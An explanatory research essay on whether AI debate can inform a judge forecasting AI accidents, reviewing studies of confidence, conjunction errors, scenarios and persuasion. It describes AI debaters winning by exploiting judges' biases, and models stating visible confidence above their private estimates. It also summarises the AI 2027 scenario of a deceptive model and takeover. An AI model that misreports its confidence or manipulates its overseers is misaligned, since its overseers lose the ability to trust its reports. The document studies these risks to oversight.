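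Participants rated the credibility of confident, accurate advisers at 3.54 without feedback and 4.41 when feedback had shown that the advisers were right. But they moved about equally far towards the advice in both cases (0.89 without feedback and 0.84 with it). An experiment that measured only judges' trust in a debater might therefore underestimate how much confidence affects the verdict.

When participants could pay for feedback, 35% of those with a confident adviser ever bought any, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Participants who bought none moved 0.83 of the way towards confident advisers and 0.42 towards unconfident ones, while among buyers the adviser's confidence made no difference. Because people chose whether to buy, the result among buyers does not prove that checking removed the effect. But the experimenters assigned the advisers at random, so the adviser's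 confidence did cause the drop in checking. In a debate where the judge can check some of the claims, a debater who sounds certain may win partly because the judge never checks the records that would show the mistake.

These experiments are limited evidence about debate. The gap between 95% and 30% confidence is far wider than the gap between 95% and 70%. Participants also heard one adviser at a time, and nobody warned them that the adviser might be overconfident. A debate opponent would do that, though a judge who didn't know the outcomes might take the objection as a sign of weakness.

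The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which reports on tens of thousands of forecasts collected over about two decades from 284 experts on politics and economics. Experts who were more famous and more in demand with the media tended to be less accurate and more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. This correlation may arise because editors choose confident experts, or because fame makes experts overconfident. Most of Tetlock's questions did resolve, but audiences rarely saw a tally of an expert's past forecasts, so they had little basis for holding experts to their records.

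### Confident good news

Judges may also have hopes about the outcome. Stavrova and Evans (2019), in *Examining the trade‐off between confidence and optimism in future forecasts*, asked 144 people to imagine owning a small clothing business and hiring two analysts to forecast next year's sales. In one version, the analyst who was 80% certain predicted a 5% rise in sales, and the analyst who was 76% certain predicted a 1% rise. The other version swapped the predictions.

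Participants rated which analyst they would rely on from 1 to 9, where 5 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the more confident analyst. The average was 6.61 when the more confident analyst was also more optimistic. When the more confident analyst was less optimistic, the average was 5.31, which the experimenters could not distinguish from no preference. If the effects of confidence and optimism simply add up, greater confidence shifted ratings towards an analyst by about 0.96 points and greater optimism by about 0.65. This is a rough calculation from a single scenario, in which the analysts' confidence differed by only four percentage points.

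A minister who hopes to avoid a fight with industry might also prefer to hear that licensing would achieve little. A debater trained on verdicts could discover such hopes and use them. In another experiment, Stavrova and Evans asked people to act as forecasters, and these participants chose methods that gave more optimistic but less reliable predictions. They also overestimated how much the business owners cared about optimism, so they may have given up reliability for no benefit. An AI debater trained on thousands of verdicts would have much better information than they did about what pleases its judge.

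### Doubt about the event and doubt about oneself

The evidence so far suggests that calibrated debaters will lose, but several of these experiments mix two kinds of uncertainty. An adviser may be unsure because the event depends on chance or because they know little about it. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, varied the two separately in eleven studies with 4,806 participants.

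Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes studies in which advisers expressed different degrees of certainty about sports matches. Some said flatly that the Chicago Cubs would win, while others began with "I am not sure, but". Others gave the Cubs a 57% chance, called them more likely to win, or predicted a range for the total score. Every version was good advice because it was based on betting-market data.

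Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were not sure, but not to those who stated probabilities or ranges. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to choose the one whose advice was uncertain. The one exception, according to Chicago Booth Review, was that participants disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably".

The calibrated debater might therefore lose little by saying, "There is a 10% chance of a major accident, and the record of earlier licensing regimes supports that figure." It would probably lose more by saying, "I'm not sure, but perhaps there is some chance of an accident," because although both statements admit uncertainty, the second also makes the debater sound as if it has not studied the question.

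Gaertig and Simmons (2023) went on to measure whether people act on uncertain advice. In twelve studies, 17,615 participants predicted sports results, other people's survey answers or the number of American deaths from COVID-19 by a future date, and could earn money for accuracy. They then saw a forecast from a statistical model or a human adviser. Some saw only a best guess, while others also saw a confidence interval, a range that should contain the result with a stated probability. In one study, the best guess was that two American football teams would score 45 points in total, and some participants also learned that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

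In most of these studies, participants chose between their own prediction and the adviser's. In eleven of the twelve, those who saw the interval followed the advice more often or to a greater degree, though the difference was not always statistically significant. The pattern did not depend on the quality of the advice or on whether participants knew the adviser's past performance. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that an adviser who claims to know exactly what will happen may lack credibility, and that an interval helps people see when their own guess is unreasonable.

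This is good news for honest debaters, because a judge who has no track record to check won't necessarily penalize them for giving an honest range. But the studies compared forecasts with and without an interval. In a debate, the rival can also give an interval, but one that is too narrow. If the calibrated debater puts the chance of an accident between 3% and 20%, and the rival puts it between 9% and 11%, both have expressed uncertainty, but the rival sounds better informed. The intervals in the 2023 studies came from real data, so the results do not show how people respond to false precision.

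### Why the results differ

The findings of Price and Stone and of Gaertig and Simmons seem to conflict because the studies made different comparisons. Both of Price and Stone's advisers gave probabilities, and students preferred the more extreme ones. The 2018 studies by Gaertig and Simmons compared probabilities with flat predictions. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, participants in those studies also viewed probabilities such as 73% or 85% more favourably than ones close to 50%. People may accept probabilities as a form of advice and still be more impressed by those far from 50%.

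The 2018 studies suggest that a debater who says 70% can compete with one who says the event *will* happen. They do not show that a debater who says 70% can beat one who says 95%, which is the contest debaters would face if the rules let them defend probabilities. Price and Stone's experiments are the closest evidence on that contest, and they favour the overconfident debater.

The weight-guessing experiments fit the same account. A photographed person has a definite weight, so an adviser who is only 30% confident mostly reveals ignorance. A football score depends partly on luck, so even a perfect adviser would have to give a range. Forecasts about 2040 involve both ignorance and chance. Nobody can know which firms will make serious mistakes in the 2030s, but one debater may know far more than the other about how inspections have worked. A judge who hears "10%" can't tell from the number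 alone how much of the doubt comes from each.

Judges seem to like a confident manner combined with a numerical probability, whether or not the number is right. Debaters can use this to word their arguments, but so can dishonest ones. A debater that discovers bare certainty looks naive can offer a precise but unfounded 83% instead. This is an easy way to imitate calibrated advice, and only outcomes over many questions would reveal the difference.

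How a judge interprets confidence also depends on the judge's habits of thought. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose intuitive answers are wrong. People who scored low took high confidence as a sign of expertise. People who scored high tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and regarded moderately confident forecasters as more expert, unless the situation seemed to justify certainty. The effect held for financial advice, product performance and sport, both when people rated a single forecaster and when they chose between forecasters.

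A reflective judge would therefore be a better choice for the licensing debate, but not a complete solution, because distrust of high confidence is still a reaction to presentation. If the evidence supports 95%, a judge who prefers moderate forecasts will wrongly favour the debater who says 70%. The judge needs to know how much certainty the evidence allows, and on a question about AI accidents under an untried law, the debaters may disagree about that too.

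Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. An adviser could look better by lowering average confidence and varying it more. Variation is a sensible cue, because someone who knows a subject can usually tell easy questions from hard ones. A judge could use it even in a debate about a single forecast if the debaters stated their confidence in each supporting claim. A debater who gives 95% to a company count and 60% to a guess about company behaviour at least distinguishes between them. But a debater could also vary its numbers for effect, and although the judge can check the company count, the judge may have only the stated confidence to go on for the guess about behaviour.

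### AI debaters that both expect to win

An AI debater may overstate its case without trying to mislead the judge. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested this with ten language models and six policy questions adapted from a school debating championship. They ran 60 debates between different models, each with an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, both debaters privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100 and explained their reasoning.

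Policy questions of this type have no answer key, but the experiment could still detect overconfidence because only one side can win a debate. The two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning should therefore add up to 100%. After the opening speeches, which the models wrote before seeing each other's arguments, the average estimate was 72.9%. It rose to 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the final speeches, when the two sides' estimates added up to about 167% on average. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended at 75% or higher.

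Some models may have been better debaters than others, so Prasad and Nguyen also had each model debate a copy of itself. They told the models that their opponents were equally capable, yet average confidence started at 64.1% and rose to 75.2%. When they told the models that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence started at 50.0% but still rose to 57.1%. Gemini 2.0 Flash was an exception to the initial overconfidence, with an average opening estimate of about 43% in debates against itself.

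The growing confidence is partly excusable, because when a model estimated its chance of winning after the rebuttal or the final speech, it had seen its own latest speech but not the opponent's. A debater that has just made a good point might reasonably raise its estimate. But a well-calibrated debater would also expect the opponent to have just made one, so the average should have stayed near 50%.

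People also overestimate their chances of winning. Prasad and Nguyen cite an earlier study in which American college debaters put theirs at 65% on average. The students' estimates varied much more than the models', with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, against about 8 for the models' opening estimates in debates with other models. This difference matters because confidence can help a judge only if it is higher when the debater is right. If nearly every AI debater is about 80% confident on nearly every question, a judge who uses confidence as a cue can learn almost nothing from it but may still respond to it.

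The experiment measured debaters' confidence that they would win, not the calibration of their forecasts. A debater could correctly believe that the risk of an accident is 10% and wrongly believe that it is sure to convince the judge. The models did fail to lower their estimates of winning after reading opposing arguments, and a debater whose forecast was too high would also need to lower it in response to such arguments. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Among the ten models they tested, Prasad and Nguyen found no sign that those with higher benchmark scores or explicit reasoning were less overconfident.

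The experimenters tried using AI judges to decide who had won, with little success. Judge models disagreed with each other, and the same judge could give different verdicts on the same debate. The side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time, although the experimenters had tried to balance the questions. That imbalance could justify high confidence from the opposing side, but the proposing side's confidence should then be equally low.

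Training on human approval may be one cause of models' overconfidence. Prasad and Nguyen cite research that found models more inclined to express high certainty, even when wrong, after training on people's preferences. Debate training without an answer key would also reward approval, from a judge who compares two speakers directly. If the judge favours the surer speaker, each round of training could make the models more overconfident. Such emphatic wording may also partly explain why AI-written arguments persuade people.

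When Prasad and Nguyen told the models to consider explicitly why the opponent might win, average confidence rose only from 67.0% to 70.1% over the debate. This removed most of the escalation, but the models remained overconfident. These estimates were also private, and a debater with a well-calibrated private estimate can still argue as if it were certain. When the experimenters let both sides see the estimates, the models sometimes also gave a number in their private reasoning. In about a fifth of those cases, the visible estimate differed from the private number, and it usually overstated the model's confidence.

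## Detailed scenarios and believed probability

A debater can make a forecast convincing without claiming great confidence, by telling a story. Suppose the debater who opposes the licence describes how it could backfire. A developer moves its largest training run to a country without inspectors, cuts its testing budget to pay for the move, misses a dangerous flaw, sells the model to a power company anyway, and the flaw causes a major accident. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is

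0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

A story with five steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, has about a 33% chance of coming true in full. A sixth such step would lower this to 26%. Adding detail can never make a story more probable, because whenever the longer version happens, the shorter one does too. But the longer version may be easier to believe, since each step gives a reason to expect the next.

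The 33% is the chance of this particular story, but an accident could also happen in other ways. If one in ten of the futures where this story doesn't happen still contains an accident, the total chance of an accident is about 39%. A judge must keep these two probabilities separate, which is difficult when the story is told well.

### Adding a cause to a forecast

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people obey the conjunction rule, which says that two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone. In July 1982, they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and*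 the two superpowers would suspend relations. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high.

The table shows this result and two similar ones. The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Participants | Event alone | Event with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
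| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

In the flood question, the students gave the higher estimate to the narrower event, a flood with a specified cause in one part of North America, rather than to a flood from any cause anywhere on the continent.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people more naturally judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. An invasion of Poland would make a diplomatic break quite likely, and this high conditional probability raises people's estimate for the pair. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. In it, 58% of students thought a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When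 the question instead paired one man's heart attack with the age of a second, unrelated man, the error rate halved to 29%.

Adding a motive has a similar effect. Students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked possible findings by likelihood. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. The share was 50% when the option added that he did it *to prevent the employee from talking to the police*. In the licensing debate, "the developer moves abroad to escape the inspectors" may sound more probable than "the developer moves abroad", even though the second also covers moves for cheap electricity or lower taxes.

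### How well the conjunction effect has held up

The forecasters in Istanbul may not have reasoned badly. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. An analyst who had not thought of Poland might learn from the question about a plausible route to a diplomatic break, and could sensibly raise the estimate. In that case, the 0.14% estimate was too low because forecasters had not imagined that route, and the longer question helped correct it. A detailed scenario in a debate can therefore inform a judge as well as mislead one.

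The objection does not apply when the same person compares both statements. In the most famous version, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and taken part in protests. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second option. The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist, so the researchers changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement," but the error rate fell only to 57%. When another group chose which statement to bet on for an imagined $10 prize, 56% still chose the longer one. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error when they rated the two statements on a scale.

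Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* summarises the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's criticism that many of these errors disappear when the question concerns frequencies instead of probabilities. The 1983 experiments partly support him. When students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. Only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, and 11% when they also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55. In 2001, Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, who shared Gigerenzer's view, ran joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. With frequency wording, the effect persisted in some versions and disappeared in others, and the two sides still disagreed about why.

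People do make this error, but how often depends heavily on the question. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce it, and they say their results do not show how common it is in ordinary judgment. The minister could use one of the helpful formats, estimating the probability of each step in a story before estimating that of the whole. Counting cases would be harder because there are not a hundred licensing laws to count.

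### Listing the ways an event could happen

A debater can also raise an estimate by listing several ways an event could happen. "An accident at a power company, a hospital, a bank or anywhere else" covers the same possibilities as "an accident", so the two are equally probable. A single detailed story, however, is less probable than the event it ends in.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed support theory in 1994 to explain why such lists change people's judgments. They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and that each description has a certain support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If H is one possibility and A is its alternative, then

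judged probability of H = support for H / (support for H + support for A).

Naming specific ways an event could happen usually adds support for it, because this reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes familiar ones more prominent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the minister's support is 1 for an accident and 9 for no accident, which gives a 10% chance of an accident. If a debater lists ways an accident could happen and this doubles the support for one, the judged probability rises to 2/11, or 18%. To bring it back to 10%, the opponent would have to double the support for no accident, from 9 to 18.

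Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this effect among doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and "none of the above" received an average of 50%. The others saw a longer list with three more named diagnoses. Those three and "none of the above" received a total of 69%, although they covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, received 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

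Experts also made this error in their own field. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv the case of a 67-year-old man with a heart attack and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year, survival for one to ten years, or survival for more than ten years. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%. Exactly one of these outcomes had to happen, so the averages should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%.

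The excess disappeared when there were only two possible outcomes. One group of medical students put a patient's chance of surviving his hospital stay at 78%, and a separate group put the same patient's chance of dying there at 21%. A judge in a debate between "accident" and "no accident" may therefore give probabilities that add up to 100% even after one side's list of scenarios has inflated its share, so checking the total would not reveal the inflation.

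The same study showed that listing possibilities can change decisions. Students read about a woman with a fever and a headache, and 20% recommended a brain scan when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32% recommended the scan, although the symptoms were the same. A minister who hears a list of possible disasters might likewise adopt a precaution without learning anything new about the risk.

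Listing examples can also lower people's estimates. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, describes earlier work by Steven Sloman and colleagues in which people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease". Weak or unusual examples may keep people from thinking of stronger ones they would have come up with unaided, such as cancer. In four experiments with 1,115 participants, Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that varied examples led to higher estimates overall than similar ones. A debater arguing that AI is likely to cause an accident could therefore weaken the case by naming three obscure ways it might happen, and should do better with strong examples from different industries.

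### Imagining an outcome

People may judge an event more likely just because they have imagined it. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll had people imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. But the event has to be easy to imagine. In a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman and colleagues, students thought they were more likely to catch a disease after imagining its familiar, concrete symptoms, and less likely after struggling to imagine vague ones.

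In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock tried a more elaborate exercise, scenario planning, on political experts. Consultants sell it to businesses as a cure for overconfidence, on the theory that people who work through several possible futures will be less sure of any one of them. The experts worked through scenarios for the possible break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. According to the economics website Econlib (2006), their probabilities for rival outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

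If every figure were too high by the same proportion, dividing by 1.58 would correct them, and an outcome rated at 40% would fall to about 25%. But the exercise mostly made the experts less accurate, because they raised their estimates for events that did not happen. Accuracy fell most among foxes who specialized in the subject. Foxes, Tetlock's term for people who draw on many ideas, were generally his better forecasters. Hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory, dismissed the stranger scenarios and kept their estimates lower.

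Canada's break-up may once have been likely even though it never happened, and two topics are a small sample. But the total of 158% is an error whatever happened afterwards. This error also complicates the choice of a judge for the licensing debate. A reflective judge may be better at resisting a show of confidence, but could be more easily swayed by a series of detailed stories because they give every possibility a fair hearing.

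### Arguments that supply no new evidence

AI models can produce such stories on demand for almost any claim. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested how much AI-written arguments shift people's sense of what is plausible. They took 100 everyday questions from two commonsense tests, each with the correct answer and one wrong answer. For each answer, GPT-4o wrote one argument that it was plausible and one that it was not. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The correct answer was a bedroom, and the argument against it was that many people share one.

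These arguments drew attention to circumstances that would make an answer more or less plausible, much as a scenario does for a forecast, but offered no evidence about the situation. People rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and the table shows how their average ratings differed from ratings without any argument.

| Test | Answer | Argument for | Argument against | Both arguments |
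|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations | Correct | −0.26 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| Social situations | Wrong | +0.47 | −0.49 | +0.05 |
| General knowledge | Correct | −0.44 | −1.08 | −0.65 |
| General knowledge | Wrong | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.17 |

Arguments in favour of an answer raised people's ratings of wrong answers but lowered their ratings of correct ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that an argument for something obvious makes people wonder why it needs one. If a debater argues at length that a bedroom is a plausible place to listen to the radio, a listener may conclude that it is only plausible. The 17 AI models that rated answers did not react this way. Among the OpenAI models, supporting arguments raised the average rating of correct answers by about a quarter of a point and of wrong answers by about one point.

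The column for both arguments comes closest to a debate. On the social questions, people rated correct and wrong answers about 1.8 points apart without arguments and 1.0 apart with both. On the general knowledge questions, the gap shrank from 1.9 to 1.5. Hearing both sides made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, at least on questions they could already answer well alone.

This is a limited warning about debates in which neither side supplies evidence, because the two arguments did not respond to each other and the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study. For the social questions, chance could also explain the small overall shift in human ratings after supporting arguments alone. A minister has no ready answer about AI accidents in 2040 that arguments could make worse, so debate has more potential to help. But a minister's weaker starting opinion may also be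 easier to change.

### What an opponent can do about a story

An opponent can reply most directly by multiplying the probabilities of the five steps, which gives the story only a 33% chance even on its teller's own figures. The judge can easily check that arithmetic.

Judges may not find the reply persuasive. Tversky and Kahneman came close to testing this when they showed 58 students two arguments about Linda. The valid argument was that every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The other relied on Linda's resemblance to a feminist, and 65% of the students found it more convincing. When the problem was about rolls of a die, 76% of 88 students chose the valid argument. People seem more willing to accept the logic of probability when the subject is a game of chance. A story about how companies react to inspectors is probably closer to the Linda problem, because the judge already has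 an idea of how companies behave.

An opponent can also misuse multiplication by dividing an event into so many steps that it looks unlikely. Ten steps at 80% give 11%, which is misleading if some steps were unnecessary or if the early ones make the later ones nearly certain. A developer that has already moved abroad to avoid inspectors, for example, is more likely than most to cut its testing budget. The opponent might also present the 33% as the chance of an accident and leave out every other route to one. The judge then has to decide whether the steps are the right ones, which can't be done by checking the arithmetic.

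The opponent can also tell a rival story, perhaps one in which inspectors find a dangerous model just in time. Redelmeier and colleagues similarly recommend that doctors spell out alternative diagnoses to reduce overconfidence in one. The two debaters' stories might offset each other, but not necessarily in proportion to the evidence, and some outcomes are easier to narrate than others. Tversky and Kahneman note that thinking in scenarios makes an outcome reached by a chain of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways. An accident makes a single dramatic story, while thirteen years without one consist of many small things going right. The debater who predicts no accident may therefore be at a disadvantage even if both sides have equally good writers.

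No published experiment appears to have compared these replies in a debate over a forecast. A direct test would give judges the same detailed scenario with no reply, with a reply that multiplies out the steps, or with a rival scenario. Using many questions that resolve within months, the experimenters could see which reply brings the judges' probabilities closer to the outcomes. For now, the case for an opponent rests on the arithmetic being easy to check, and the students' response to Linda gives some reason to doubt that easy checking is enough.

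### AI 2027

The best-known detailed forecast about AI is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It describes, almost month by month, how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research. China steals one of OpenBrain's models early in 2027, the company has a superhuman AI programmer by March, and in the autumn a committee must decide whether to keep using a model that seems to be deceiving its makers. The story then splits into one ending in which OpenBrain races ahead and AI systems wipe out humanity, and another in which it slows down and people remain in control.

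The whole sequence must be much less likely than any one of its events, and its authors did not claim otherwise. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task), and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The most likely year can still be improbable. If 2027 has a 20% chance and no other year has more than 15%, 2027 is the best single guess but has an 80% chance of being wrong. Readers who remember a vivid story set in 2027 may easily forget that distinction.

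The authors backed the story with quantitative models, and these drew detailed objections. In June 2025, a blogger who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One target was a model of the length of task that AI systems can complete. In one version of it, each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the doubling before. If the first doubling takes time T, then infinitely many doublings take

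T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, AI systems could complete tasks of unlimited length after 45 months, however short their tasks were at the start. The result therefore depends mostly on the assumption that doubling times shrink, and much less on the data on current systems. Eli Lifland, a co-author, accepted some of the corrections and defended the general approach. The exchange was useful in the way debate is supposed to be, because the critic could examine the model's equations and code. But it concerned a technical supplement that many readers of the story will never have opened.

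Early in 2026, the authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario puts the superhuman programmer in March 2027, 23 months after its publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take about 35 months, until March 2028. This rough calculation assumes that the ratio stays constant, which is doubtful because AI systems speed up their own development in the scenario.

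This grading was possible because the scenario gave dated figures, which showed its authors that they had expected too much too soon. A vague prediction of rapid progress would have been harder to fault. Detail lowers the probability that a whole story will come true, but it can also give critics more to check if the details concern things people can measure before the decision.

A story also becomes more likely to come true as its early steps happen. In the five-step example, once the first two steps have happened, the chance that the whole story comes true rises from 33% to 0.8³, or 51%, even if nobody has learned anything about the last three steps. The opponent can then multiply only the probabilities of those three steps to argue that the story is unlikely.

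The grading of *AI 2027* likewise leaves its later steps largely untested. Benchmark scores from 2025 are evidence about how fast AI systems improve, and so about when a superhuman programmer might arrive. They are much weaker evidence about whether a more capable system would deceive its makers, or whether a committee would vote to stop using it. The forecasters graded their own work and had to decide how to combine different measures into one figure, so an independent grader might have reached a somewhat different percentage. Even a perfect score on the 2025 predictions would mainly have shown that they understood the trends in AI capabilities. A debater could still cite that score in support of the whole story, and a judge who had watched the early predictions come true might find the ending more credible than the evidence warrants.

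## Length, wording and speaking order

A debater can also gain an advantage without changing its story, by writing more, choosing different words or speaking first. An experimenter can measure this by rewriting one side's speeches and leaving the rest of the debate unchanged. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) did this at Brown University with debates about detective stories, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*.

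### Altered speeches in detective debates

The researchers used four short mysteries with known culprits. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers had thought that person guilty. The judges had not read the story. Each debater described facts that favoured its accusation, then argued for that accusation, then answered the other debater. The researchers told both debaters not to invent facts.

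Each story had one unaltered debate and 16 altered versions, for a total of 68 debates. In each altered version, a model rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal and left the other side's speeches unchanged. There were four kinds of alteration: extra length, technical vocabulary, common errors of reasoning, and heavier reliance on the facts the debater had stated at the start. The model rewrote the true side's speeches in half of the altered debates and the false side's in the other half, so a judge who always chose the altered side would have been right half the time.

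The analysis covered 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned a small bonus for identifying the culprit. 66.9% of judges sided with the first speaker when that speaker had the altered speeches, compared with 49.7% when the second speaker had them. The average shift towards the altered side is half of that gap, or 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. In the log-odds model, this is a presentation advantage of about 0.37.

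This result may not apply equally to both speakers. In the unaltered debates, 70.8% of judges sided with the first speaker. Altering the first speaker's speeches did not raise that share, while altering the second speaker's lowered it by 21 points. The first speaker's share may already have been too high to rise much. Chance may also have played a part, because only 72 people judged unaltered debates. The main analysis assumes that an alteration helps either speaker equally, so the 8.6 points may be an average of two different effects.

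No single kind of alteration had a statistically significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for reasoning errors to 11.1 for extra length, but only 72 to 76 people judged each kind. The longer speeches also contained another supporting reason, so even a significant result would not have isolated the effect of length.

Most people did not recognise the alteration. About 55% of those who judged altered debates said they had noticed biased presentation, but so did 49% of those who judged unaltered ones. People who correctly named the altered side had chosen it less often than the others (48% against 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit. They named the altered side after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Neither debating experience nor familiarity with the type of alteration clearly protected people.

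### Speaking order or harder stories

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap is much larger than the effect of the alterations, but it may have little to do with order, because Liu and colleagues never swapped the order within a story. The true side spoke first in every debate about two stories and second in every debate about the other two. If the second pair of stories was harder, the same gap would appear.

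The researchers also had six AI models judge every debate. In a count of the published verdicts, the AI judges were right 43% of the time when the true side spoke first and 63% when it spoke second, almost the reverse of the human result. So the second pair of stories was not harder for every kind of judge. People may favour the first speaker and these models the second, or the clues in each story may suit one kind of judge better. Only debates that used the same story in both speaking orders could separate these explanations.

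Across all 68 debates, people judged correctly about 52% of the time and the AI judges about 53%, barely better than chance. Accuracy was low partly because the researchers had picked innocent suspects who looked guilty. There was no comparison group that judged without a debate, so these figures do not show whether the debates helped or hurt.

Among judges who explained their verdicts, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Most of those who relied on physical evidence had judged one of the two easier stories, which accounts for some of the difference. But the gap was wider within the necklace story, at 85% against 25%. In that story, the culprit's heels had left marks in a carpet, while many of the judges who went wrong had focused on an innocent colonel's large pockets. This fits the idea that judges do better when they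 focus on something they can check. However, the judges who relied on physical evidence sided with the altered debater as often as the others did.

### From detective stories to the licensing debate

An ordinary rewrite would probably achieve less than the 8.6 points. Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it changed at least one AI judge's verdict in favour of the altered side and changed none the other way. If a version failed this test, they generated another.

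Debate training repeats a similar selection many more times, because the algorithm reinforces whatever wins. The Brown experiment can be read as a mild version of training against an AI judge, followed by a test on people. Speeches that had moved the AI judge also moved people, which is worrying on that reading, but the selection may have added nothing, because the researchers did not show people any debates that had failed the filter. They also told the models which styles to use, so they did not test whether a model would find those styles through training. Kenton and colleagues' critic did learn to write at greater length through training.

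The debates contained no forecasts. Presentation might count for more in a debate about accidents in 2040, because the debate would not include the evidence that settles the question, as a detective story does.

Other differences suggest a smaller effect. A minister would have more time than someone doing a 15-minute online task, could ask advisers to check claims, and might hold settled views about regulation that a change of wording would not shift. The Brown judges also had to name one suspect. A slight change of opinion is enough to reverse that choice for someone close to 50/50, but it might move the same person's probability estimate by only a few points.

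### Persuaders held to human length and speed

Length also matters in live conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with a persuader. They did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI model.

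The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points further than they did (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1).

Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They still lost by 4.1 points. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' messages, the estimated difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

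| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Factual claims per conversation | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | About 3 | −6.0 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | About 4.5 | −4.1 points |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | About 12 | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | About 37 | 0 |

The first row gives 6.0 points rather than 4.6 because it uses only the AI conversations from the debaters' own experiment, while the 4.6 figure pools three experiments. The debaters' claim counts are calculated from the reported increase after coaching, 1.6 claims or 54%. The researchers restricted length and speed together, so their result does not show which mattered more.

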